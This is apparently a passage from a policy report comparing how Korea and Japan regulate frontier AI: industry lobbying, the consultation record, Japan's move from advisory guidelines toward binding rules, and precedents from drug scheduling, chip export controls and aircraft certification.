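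Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) put drafts of the decree, two notices and five guidelines online in September 2025 and surveyed opinion on them. It then revised the decree and opened it to formal comment from anyone for 40 days. Its November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, gave 21 January 2026 as the deadline for comments on the notices and guidelines. MSIT issued its guidelines on frontier safety the next day, so late comments can hardly have affected them.

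MSIT runs its help desk for companies through KOSA, according to the International Trade Administration. The desk aims to answer complex questions within 14 days, DigitalToday reports, and the ministry planned regional briefings with the startup industry. KOSA therefore gathers companies' complaints about the rules and also helps the ministry explain them. This is convenient for small companies, but the patients and job applicants whom the rules are meant to protect will rarely contact such a desk.

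Civic groups, like anyone else, could comment on the drafts. The National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the president, also invited People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Digital Justice Network to a separate meeting. According to DigitalToday's *National AI Strategy Committee holds civil society meeting on AI Basic Society*, the meeting was about the social policy in the government's AI action plan, which has little to do with frontier models.

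### The 2026 working group

The working group that MSIT launched in March 2026 gave civil society a more formal role. Academic bodies, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee recommended its initial members, more than 40 experts. The group has three subcommittees, one for academia and the legal system, one for industry and one for civil society. DigitalToday lists the nominating bodies but not the members, so it's hard to judge how balanced the group is, especially the academic subcommittee.

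ZDNet Korea reported that by September the group had about 50 members and a smaller team had started turning its discussions into draft articles. People at the level of subcommittee chair sit on that team, because the organisers felt that written minutes didn't convey everything the group's members had meant. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, handles the practical work. The team also covers AI agents, robots and the bills before the National Assembly, and MSIT wants to pursue changes before the end of 2026.

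Where the subcommittees disagree sharply, NIA may prepare two or more versions of an article. If it publishes them, outsiders could see which version industry wanted and which one the ministry chose. That would be much better evidence of industry's influence than is available from Korea so far.

The National AI Strategy Committee has since narrowed the choices by adopting principles for all AI legislation on 6 November. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation to start with amending existing laws"; 김, 2026) reports that rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. The government will legislate quickly if AI misuse causes actual harm to life, physical safety or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it. A working-group member who wants new duties for frontier developers now has to argue against the principle of not adding duties, and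 the exception may come too late to prevent a first accident.

### What companies asked for in 2025

CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, filed its comments on the draft decree in October 2025. It called the safety duties for large systems "not onerous" and close to what companies already did voluntarily, but it wanted MSIT to abandon the compute threshold and judge systems by their capabilities. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to models above the threshold. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual estimate of training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-thirtieth of the Korean threshold. CCIA also warned that the rule would fall mainly on American companies and might breach Korea's trade commitments.

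If MSIT kept a threshold, CCIA wanted it to review the figure periodically, apply it only to base models and exclude fine-tuned versions. It also wanted the decree to contain all three conditions for coverage, on compute, technology and risk. MSIT kept the threshold, pointing to the American figure of 10^26. CCIA had more success with the three conditions, which BSA's later filing places in the decree. The September draft already let the minister consider technology and risk, so the conditions didn't originate with CCIA, but they may have moved from guideline to decree. That would give developers some certainty and leave the ministry less freedom to widen the duty.

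CCIA's other main request was a moratorium on enforcement for at least six months and preferably a year. On 8 September, MSIT had already announced a guidance period before fines. In February, Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* had reported a call from others for two to three years. MSIT later decided to suspend most investigations too, which went beyond its September plan and came much closer to the moratorium CCIA wanted.

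The software lobby BSA sent MSIT comments in March 2025, before there was a draft, and three more times that year. On 3 October BSA (2025) asked for changes to the draft rules, including an exemption for minor modifications. Twelve days later it asked for an amendment to the act that would suspend companies' obligations. It also wanted the act to define high-impact AI and divide duties between developers and deployers. On this point it agreed with the House of Lords committees that the main policy belongs in the statute. The Assembly amended the act in December, but mostly to promote AI, and companies' duties began on time.

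The December filing shows that the ministry didn't always do what BSA wanted. BSA repeated several requests, which suggests that the November draft hadn't met them, and asked MSIT to withdraw changes that had made the transparency duties more complicated. Bills in the Assembly later included similar ideas. One would exempt simple edits from labelling. Another, by Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would have developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add visible ones, 안 reports. The legislators may have listened to companies or noticed the same confusion themselves.

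### BSA's request to postpone the safety notice

BSA's August 2026 filing bears directly on frontier models. It lists 46 members, none of them Korean. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but most, such as Adobe, SAP and Zoom, are better known for software products than for training frontier models.

The main request was that MSIT defer the binding notice until the working group had finished and the ministry had settled any amendments to the act. MSIT should then consult again on a new draft. BSA gave three reasons:

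- Companies would prepare risk assessments and reporting systems for rules that might soon change.
- The notice would add another layer to the act, the decree and the guidelines without explaining how it fits with the guidelines.
- It would pre-empt the working group on the basic design of Article 32.

BSA, which disclosed that it belonged to the working group, was therefore asking the ministry to withhold binding rules until that group had reached its conclusions. The request was not improper, and the worry about wasted preparation is reasonable. But frontier developers face no 24-hour reporting deadline until the notice takes effect, and BSA proposed no date by which the wait should end.

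The rest of the filing dealt with the draft's wording, including the undefined terms in the fine-tuning example. BSA agreed that incident reporting should have a high threshold but found the draft too vague. Fundamental rights under Korea's constitution include privacy, property and the choice of occupation, so a company can't easily tell which infringements count. BSA also asked MSIT to:

- specify which company must report, since a developer may not hear about an incident at a customer's site;
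- lengthen the 24-hour deadline for the first report;
- replace the 15-day limit for the final report with "as soon as practicable";
- let companies rely on the procedures they already use for cybersecurity incidents.

The first of these would probably make the public safer, because two companies can each assume that the other has reported. Removing the 15-day limit would mostly help companies.

In October, by contrast, the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI) sent MSIT 19 requests, including one to finalise the safety notices quickly because companies didn't know what to prepare. Busan Ilbo reported on 29 October that neither notice was yet in force, though MSIT had published the one on high-impact AI for comment in March and the one on frontier safety in July. Few Korean companies train models near 10^26 FLOP, so most of FKI's members have little to lose from a strict frontier notice.

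FKI's first request could still matter for frontier safety. FKI wants the law to treat AI that a company uses only internally, or shares with its affiliates, differently from AI it sells. High-impact systems would stay covered, but Busan Ilbo mentions no similar exception for high-performance AI. Without one, the change would strengthen the argument that Article 32 doesn't apply to models a developer keeps in-house.

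| Who asked | Request | What followed | Can it be traced to the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, October 2025 | Drop the compute threshold | MSIT kept 10^26 | Refused |
| CCIA, October 2025 | Put all three conditions in the decree | The decree contains them, according to BSA | Plausibly |
| CCIA, October 2025 | Suspend enforcement for six to 12 months | No fines for at least a year, and later few investigations | Fines: no, MSIT had announced this first. Investigations: possibly |
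| BSA, October 2025 | Suspend companies' duties | Duties began in January 2026 | Refused |
| BSA, October and December 2025 | Exempt minor modifications from transparency duties | Apparently not in the November draft | Refused, though a 2026 bill would exempt simple edits |
| Civil society, November 2025 (Lee) | Objected to the delay in fines | MSIT kept the delay and suspended most investigations | Refused |
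| BSA, August 2026 | Postpone the safety notice | Not in force on 29 October | Possibly, but MSIT had been late before |
| FKI, October 2026 | Finalise the notices quickly | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

### What a match between request and outcome can show

MSIT's job includes promoting the AI industry. In April 2025, months before the October filings, its minister repeated that the government wanted minimum regulation, according to the International Trade Administration. So MSIT might well have delayed fines without any lobbying.

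Some invented numbers show why it matters how likely each decision was without industry influence. Suppose MSIT had an 80 per cent chance of delaying fines without industry influence and a 95 per cent chance with it. An observer who starts at even odds and then sees the delay should put the chance of influence at 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or 54 per cent. Now suppose MSIT had a 10 per cent chance of dropping its investigations without influence and a 50 per cent chance with it. The same calculation gives 50 ÷ (50 + 10), or 83 per cent.

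The decision to drop investigations is therefore stronger evidence of industry influence, because it departed from the ministry's own plan. But officials may have realised that they lacked the staff to investigate anyone, and any pressure that did work could as easily have come from Korean startups as from CCIA.

Comparing drafts can also miss influence. The 74 task-force meetings took place before MSIT released the first draft, so if companies talked officials out of a proposal in the spring of 2025, it would not appear in any published text. That draft already set the threshold at 10^26 rather than the EU's 10^25, and the published record doesn't show who argued for the higher number.

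Some evidence suggests that MSIT did not simply do what companies wanted. It cut the deadline for a first incident report from seven days to 24 hours after BSA had commented four times, and it also widened the definition of risk.

### Japan's expert councils

In Japan, companies took part before there was a bill. In July 2024, the AI Strategy Council, a government panel of experts, set up a study group on AI regulation. Under the Cabinet Office's terms of reference, its meetings were closed in principle. The chair was to publish an account of them but could withhold all or part of it.

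The study group's 14 listed members include five academics and five people from companies or trade associations: Fujitsu, the telecoms group NTT, the software and deep-learning associations, and Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, whose delegate worked for the electronics company NEC. The others are two lawyers from commercial firms, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute and one consumer representative. The list includes no one from a foreign AI developer or from an organisation of authors, artists or publishers.

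Many of the same interests are also represented on the communications ministry's AI council. In September 2025 its members included a vice-chair of Keidanren who also advised NEC, the chairman of Fujitsu, the president of NTT Data and the head of IBM Japan's research laboratory. Two professors, Yutaka Matsuo and Susumu Hirano, belonged to both bodies.

A seat on such a council lets a company shape a proposal before anyone else sees it, and closed meetings make it hard to learn who suggested what. Japan's act imposes no penalties on companies, which presumably suited Keidanren. But a government that wanted Japan to be the friendliest country for AI might have chosen the same design without industry's influence. It is also hard to tell how much companies influenced the AI Basic Plan, since the act had already committed the government to promoting AI before ministers wrote the plan. The membership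 lists are therefore only weak evidence that companies influenced the rules, though they are good evidence that companies had access.

The 2026 code of principles for generative AI had a more open process. The Cabinet Office held a public consultation before adopting the final version in August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Authors and artists want to know whether developers trained on their work, while developers, including the foreign ones that the code covers, want to keep their data secret. The code asks developers to publish information about their training data but lets them withhold trade secrets, or reject a principle if they explain why. The result looks like a compromise that favors developers, though the Cabinet Office could not have demanded much more because the act grants no power to compel disclosure.

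### How companies can improve the rules

Companies often find faults that officials have missed. 서울신문 reported on MSIT's revision of its guideline on high-impact AI. The revision is probably the clearest improvement so far, because companies had been asking the help desk which systems counted as high-impact, and a company that knows the law covers it is more likely to comply.

For frontier models, the best example is BSA's point that a company that fine-tunes a model past the threshold can't see the original developer's test results. FKI has suggested a remedy for the same problem in high-impact AI. Developers now only have to try to share information with the companies that deploy their systems. FKI would require them to hand over their plans for managing risks and protecting users. MSIT could put a similar duty in the frontier notice. It should be warier of FKI's suggestion that this handover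 replace publication on company websites, because the public would then learn less.

The periodic review of the threshold that CCIA proposed would also help, because officials would have to check whether efficient models had fallen below the limit. MSIT need not wait for any of this. It could correct the definitions, issue the notice now and amend it when the working group finishes. BSA argues for delay mainly because the rules may soon change, but that is true of almost any rule made under a framework statute.

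## Whether Japan's law can be hardened without new legislation

Japan's government can rewrite its AI plan and guidelines within weeks, but the AI Promotion Act gives it no way to make companies follow them. By November 2026, ministers had accepted that this was a problem, and a government panel had outlined a bill to add duties and penalties. Korea, by contrast, already has binding powers but has barely used them.

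### What the act allows

The government's powers come from five parts of the act, as translated by Japanese Law Translation:

- The AI strategy headquarters drafts the national plan and coordinates the ministries. It can ask public bodies for documents and, if it finds this "particularly necessary", ask anyone else to cooperate.
- The cabinet adopts the AI Basic Plan by its own decision and can change it in the same way. The plan sets out what the government itself will do.
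- Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms.
- Article 16 tells the government to collect information on AI and to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use has infringed people's rights. It can then give guidance and advice, or "take other necessary measures".
- Article 7 requires companies that develop AI products, or use AI in their business, to cooperate with government measures.

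Article 7 and the phrase "other necessary measures" sound stronger than they are. The Future of Privacy Forum reads Article 7 as a duty only to make reasonable efforts. "Other necessary measures" can hardly include binding orders, because Japan's constitution forbids the cabinet to create penalties by order unless a statute authorises them, and the Cabinet Act applies the same rule to new duties. The AI Promotion Act authorises neither.

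If a foreign developer were about to offer Japanese customers a model that could break into a power company's network, the government could ask for the developer's test results, publish a warning and tell its own ministries not to buy the model. It couldn't make the developer hand over the results, submit to an outside test, wait for a licence or delay the release, and it couldn't fine the developer for refusing. The same limits would apply to a far more dangerous model, because nothing in the act depends on what a model can do.

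### How advice can change what companies do

Publicity is the most obvious source of pressure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Japanese news outlets expected the government to be able to name companies involved in serious infringements, which could hurt those companies in a business culture that values reputation highly. Publicity should work best on companies with many Japanese customers and least well on a developer whose model reaches Japan through other companies' products.

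The government is also a large customer. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a plan to give more than 100,000 officials access to Gennai, the government's generative AI platform, from about May 2026. The firm expects the rollout to set de facto standards for suppliers on matters such as security and auditable logs. A ministry could go further and buy only frontier models that their developers have let an outside body test. But a supplier can meet this condition only for the version it sells to the state.

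Sector regulators and existing statutes do have legal force. A ministry that supervises power companies or banks may be able to restrict how they connect AI agents to their systems, and criminal law punishes a person who uses AI to commit a crime. The data protection law became stronger in July 2026, but only because the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed an amendment adding administrative fines. PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes that the law also covers foreign companies that handle personal information in connection with serving people in Japan. Under that law, a developer could be fined for misusing personal data but not for releasing a model capable of designing a pathogen.

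These tools mostly apply to the people and companies that use AI. Members of the government's working group pointed out that sector laws apply close to the point of use and leave the building and testing of models unregulated.

### The Japanese case for starting with advice

Japanese officials chose this design deliberately. A November 2025 Cabinet Office summary of the act gives two problems as its starting point: Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI, and many of its citizens were anxious about it. The office hoped the combination of promotion and risk management would become a model for the world. The expert study group behind the act had held seven meetings and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. In its interim summary, the group recommended combining existing laws with guidelines, then studying further rules for future risks.

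A defender of Japan's approach could argue that most harm from AI happens when somebody uses it, and that Japan already has laws against fraud, hacking and unsafe medical care. They could add that few frontier developers are Japanese, so strict early rules would have burdened a country trying to catch up and done little to change how American laboratories train their models. Guidelines based on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process principles also let a global developer follow one set of practices in several countries. Finally, the government must review how the act is working and take any measures it finds necessary, so it can add binding rules once it knows which risks the existing laws miss.

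The review clause is the best part of this argument, because the government did act on it within about a year. But waiting for clear evidence is dangerous if the first such evidence is a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Advice also works only if companies cooperate, and by late 2026 the government had found that some did not.

### What the government did from September 2025

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Timewell, a Japanese company that writes about the rules, puts the planned investment at more than 1 trillion yen. The plan contributed to frontier safety mainly by expanding Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) towards 200 staff, roughly the size of its British counterpart.

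AISI evaluates the safety of AI models, so its work is more relevant to frontier risk than most of the government's guidance. The act gives it no power to demand access to a model, so it can run tests only with the developer's consent. Funding may also limit its work. White & Case describe an AI budget that allocates 1.1 billion yen to governance and more than 387.3 billion to one project to build a model for robots. If the governance allocation were AISI's only funding, a staff of 200 would have about 5.5 million yen ($35,000) per person for all costs, including computing.

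The government's guidelines under Article 13 cover everyone who develops or uses AI. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) finds that they don't define "appropriateness", which they are meant to ensure, and that they encourage each organisation to take voluntary measures suited to its role. The communications and economy ministries also publish AI Business Guidelines, which are older than the act. Version 1.2, from 31 March 2026, covered AI agents and robots for the first time, Timewell reports. The ministries plan another update in March 2027. A draft would ask developers, providers and users to give agents as few permissions as possible and to be able to stop them when something goes wrong, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) ("Updated AI Business Guidelines next March"), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This is useful advice about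 a real frontier risk, and the update schedule shows that ministries can revise guidelines about once a year as products change.

The speed has made the process less open. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the government allowed less than a week for comments on the revised Basic Plan in June 2026, after a similarly short consultation on the Article 13 guidelines. It asked for about a month. Experts revising the chapter on risks in the Business Guidelines met three times between August and October, and officials did not publish the secretariat's papers for any of the meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

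The August 2026 code of principles for generative AI is voluntary and concerns intellectual property. Under the draft described in Jiji Press's *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026), developers would tell copyright holders who allege infringement whether particular web pages were in the training data. A company that chooses to comply notifies the government and updates its published information every year. Simmons & Simmons say companies need not disclose information about safety and security, which is what a frontier regulator would most want.

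| Measure | Relevance to frontier risk | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Plan, December 2025 | Some, mainly through a larger AISI | The plan places no duties on them |
| Article 13 guidelines, December 2025 | General advice on managing risk | Voluntary, with no duty to report compliance |
| Business Guidelines 1.2, March 2026 | Some, on AI agents | Voluntary, with no duty to report compliance |
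| Code of principles, August 2026 | Almost none | Too early to judge |
| Inquiries under Article 16 | The government has not said which risks they covered | Some companies did not cooperate |

The last row of the table contains the best evidence on whether advice is enough. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group wrote that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) ("Draft outline limits penalties to defying reports and orders"). The working group named neither the inquiries nor the companies, and so passed up the publicity that was supposed to make the act effective. One of the companies may have been X, whose chatbot Grok reportedly drew an official inquiry in 2026 over sexualised images of real people, but this is a guess. The Grok case would fit Article 16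 well, because the harm had already happened and the victims' rights were clear, but it has little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### The turn to binding rules

Pressure for a stronger act grew in the spring of 2026. On 19 May the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a white paper that kept the language of agile governance but raised the possibility of fines and stronger enforcement under the act, MLex (2026) reported. In June the government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan, six months after adopting the first one. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* links the revision to the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the draft, the government proposed closer cooperation with developers and foreign governments, which was about as much as it could do through a plan.

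A Cabinet Office working group on the legal system first met on 28 October. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* ("Safety duties and enforceable orders considered for high-performance AI", 日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that members found Article 16 inadequate for several reasons. Voluntary information-gathering had worked in some places and failed in others. Article 16 also presupposes that somebody's rights have already been infringed, so members asked whether the government should be able to demand reports when there is only a risk of harm.

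At its second meeting, on 11 November, the group considered a way to decide where binding law was needed. Officials had divided AI systems by whether they performed above a certain level, and risks by whether they belonged to a specified group. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system met a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three combinations. Among the companies invited to the meeting, Anthropic supported binding rules for frontier developers, while Google opposed duties that would apply before release.

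The outline of 18 November contained five elements:

- a duty to take measures against specified AI risks;
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the government to demand other reports;
- a power to recommend safety measures and then to order them;
- penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order;
- a larger role for AISI.

The specified risks are misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Kyodo, as relayed by IT之家 (2026), also described the aim as guarding against threats such as AI running out of control. Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan used them to a certain extent.

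Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that a panel outlined the bill itself on 27 November, and that the government wants to finish it soon and submit it to the Diet. The working group's outline had given no figures for penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safeguards. The maximum fine would be about 31 times Korea's but less than half a per cent of the estimated $139 million cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The threat of prison may matter more than the fine, at least to a foreign developer's managers in Japan.

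The working group called its penalties "indirect". Like most of Korea's fines, they would apply when a developer refuses to report or defies an order, not when it releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards. Members had raised emergency orders and direct penalties in October, but the November outline rejected direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI.

The focus on services offered in Japan also leaves out models that a developer keeps for its own research abroad. Japan could do little about this alone, though it could still ask for test results before such a model reached Japanese customers. Members also raised the problem of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, when the developer is unknown and there is no one to receive an order.

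### The change of prime minister

Sanae Takaichi succeeded Shigeru Ishiba as prime minister in October 2025, about seven weeks after the act took full effect. Both are from the LDP, and little changed at first. Her cabinet adopted a Basic Plan that prioritized investment, in line with the act's purpose.

The shift came later, and more capable models explain it better than the change of leader. The working group justified binding rules by citing growing concerns since 2026 about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected AI behaviour. Takaichi did support the change. On 9 November she told a French-hosted conference on AI security that Japan would review the act and related rules. She also called for closer international cooperation but didn't sign the conference's final document, according to Ziegler's (2026) *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber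 nicht zu* ("Japan's prime minister calls for more AI safety but does not agree to international rules").

Her government is loosening other rules at the same time. It plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to make AI easier to use, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Japan plans comprehensive legal reforms for the use of AI"). Recommendations are expected around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. This need not conflict with stricter frontier rules, since a government can let hospitals use AI more freely and still make a few developers report dangerous incidents. In June, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council (2026) argued for "modernising" regulation, which for them included new or tougher rules where the risk required them.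 But the same officials and Diet members may have to find time for both, and many more companies are waiting for the review than for frontier rules.

### What the cabinet can do and what needs the Diet

Without a new act, the government could put more pressure behind its advice. Ministries could amend the Business Guidelines to recommend that developers let AISI test frontier models before release, and could make such testing a condition of government contracts. The cabinet could give AISI more money, if the Diet approves the budget, and could publish the names of companies that refuse to answer inquiries. Sector ministries could use their existing powers over banks, hospitals and power companies. Together these steps might persuade the large developers that sell widely in Japan to follow the advice, since most of them already want good relations with the government.

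The cabinet can't compel a developer that refuses to cooperate. Mandatory incident reports, inspections, orders to fix or withdraw a model, licences and fines all need authority from the Diet. The bill outlined in November would provide several of these powers, though apparently not licensing.

The delay may be shorter than critics of parliaments would expect. The working group went from its first meeting to an outline in three weeks. The original act passed in May 2025, less than four months after the study group's interim report. If the amendment moved as fast from the November outline, the Diet would pass it by about late March 2027, some nine months after the draft plan warned of models like Mythos. Companies would probably get more time before the duties began. A Korean cabinet can change its decree in about two months, so without delegated powers Japan has to rely on voluntary cooperation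 for at least an extra half-year while cyber capabilities improve rapidly.

The bill will also determine how easily Japan can tighten its rules later. The working group hasn't said how high a model's performance must be before the duties apply. One member expected the compute needed for that performance to fall and wanted models classified by measured capabilities as well. If the Diet lets the cabinet set the threshold by order, Japan will have a delegated power much like Korea's, but if the act fixes the threshold as a number, the government will need another bill whenever smaller models become dangerous.

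## Whether delegated powers over technology tend to loosen or tighten

If the Diet gives the Japanese cabinet that power, Japan and Korea will both depend on ministers to use it. Governments have long held similar powers over other technologies and have used them in very different ways. British ministers banned a new drug within weeks of asking for advice, while American aviation officials left more and more of their safety checks to Boeing. We can compare such cases by asking who held the power, what led them to use it, whether they tightened or loosened the rules, and how long they took.

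### New drugs

American and British law both ban drugs largely by listing them, so a chemist who slightly alters a banned molecule may be able to sell the result until officials list it too. A compute threshold can similarly stop covering models of a given capability as developers learn to train them with less compute.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can take years to list a drug permanently, so Congress gave it the power to list drugs temporarily, described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*. After 30 days' notice, the agency can place a substance in the strictest category if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

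Acetyl fentanyl, a variant of the opioid fentanyl, reached the illegal market in 2013, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The DEA banned it, and producers moved on to other variants. On 6 February 2018, the agency imposed a two-year ban on a whole class of variants defined by chemical structure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025. A class ban is much harder to evade, but it also covers substances that nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless or useful as medicines.

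Britain first used its own temporary power, in section 2A of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, against methoxetamine, which sellers advertised as a safe alternative to ketamine. The Home Office gave its expert advisers up to 20 working days to investigate, and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (2012) replied on 23 March. Ministers made the order on 29 March and it took effect on 5 April, at most about six weeks after the referral. Parallel Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2012 Debate* (2012) shows that the Lords didn't debate it until 22 May. Parliament kept some control, because the order would have lapsed unless both houses approved it within 40 sitting days, and even with approval it would have expired after a year.

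The DEA was much slower to restrict opioids from lawful manufacturers, which have trade associations to represent them, than smuggled fentanyl. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency had raised the production quota for oxycodone, a prescription painkiller, by about 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths climbed. The industry's influence isn't the only possible explanation, since patients need painkillers. But the comparison is unusually close, because the same agency was dealing with similar drugs under the same statute.

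### AI chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without public consultation, and officials have done so many times under two presidents.

| Date | What the US government did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
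| October 2023 | Closed loopholes and covered more countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended some export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter |
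| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

Six of the ten steps tightened the rules. Four of those six have come since the start of 2025, and the government dropped or suspended three of the four within four months.

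The October 2023 rules show officials keeping up with evasion. Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed just below the 2022 limits, and BIS took a year to respond. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cited press reports at the time that further updates were expected at least annually.

The Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of a new government undoing its predecessor's work. BIS published it five days before President Biden left office, and most of its requirements were to take effect on 15 May 2025. Chip companies and allied governments objected to it, and on 13 May Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including its control on model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*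 (2026). For the 18 months in between, the rule remained legally in force, but officials ignored much of it.

A procedure that lets officials tighten controls quickly also lets them loosen controls quickly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended its presumption that it would refuse any application to sell an H200 to China, and the change took effect the day it was published (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By 11 May, officials had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Three unnamed people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200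 Exports to China*). Few of the chips had arrived by July, when he told Congress that the quantity was very small (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. The latest tightening came the following week, when BIS issued its rule on remote access, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since Morrison Foerster note that industry had expected parts of it. The Treasury secretary had also said he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

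The new limit is strict by the standards of frontier training. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' raw speed. That is about 760 H200s, which would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations if each ran at the 4 × 10^14 operations per second assumed for an AI chip in earlier examples. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

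The chip controls are only a partial precedent for frontier safety regulation. BIS uses them to keep computing power from a rival, and none of its rules requires American developers to make their models safer.

### Reporting duties under the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closer to a frontier safety law. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the threshold Korea later adopted. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence.

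By the end of January 2024 the government had said it was using these powers to obtain reports. No legislature had passed a comparable duty that quickly. In September BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, ending the duties after less than 15 months.

A finished regulation might not have done much better. The new government would have needed more steps to repeal it, but could have declined to enforce it, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. Congress had not withdrawn any power. The 1950 act arguably still allowed Commerce to demand the reports, but did not require it to.

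A new Korean president couldn't end the duties in Article 32 this way, because an act imposes them. But the cabinet could raise the compute threshold in the decree until no model met it, which would have almost the same effect.

### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so Congress has long let it authorise manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected these employees itself and ran the unit they worked in. Boeing was hurrying to bring out the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and by late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the plane's certification plans to this unit.

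The Boeing 737 MAX had a system that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, even on a reading from a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the system considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't know this when they judged how pilots should be trained. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China and the EU had already done so. It then stopped letting Boeing certify individual MAX aircraft as airworthy, and in December 2020 Congress passed stricter rules on delegation. In September 2025 the FAA began to return part of that certification work to Boeing.

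Legislators share the blame for the earlier loosening, since an act passed weeks before the first crash had pushed the FAA to delegate more. The FAA gave power to the company it regulated, which is a bigger step than a parliament giving power to a ministry. But a ministry that has few experts and receives only the developer's own risk assessment may end up in a similar position, even without formally delegating anything.

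### Korea's regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product that existing rules forbid or don't clearly allow. Korea introduced several in 2019, and MSIT runs the one for information technology. A company can ask whether any rule applies to its product. If the ministries don't answer within 30 days, the law treats the answer as no. If a rule blocks the product, officials can grant a temporary exemption, usually for two years with one extension.

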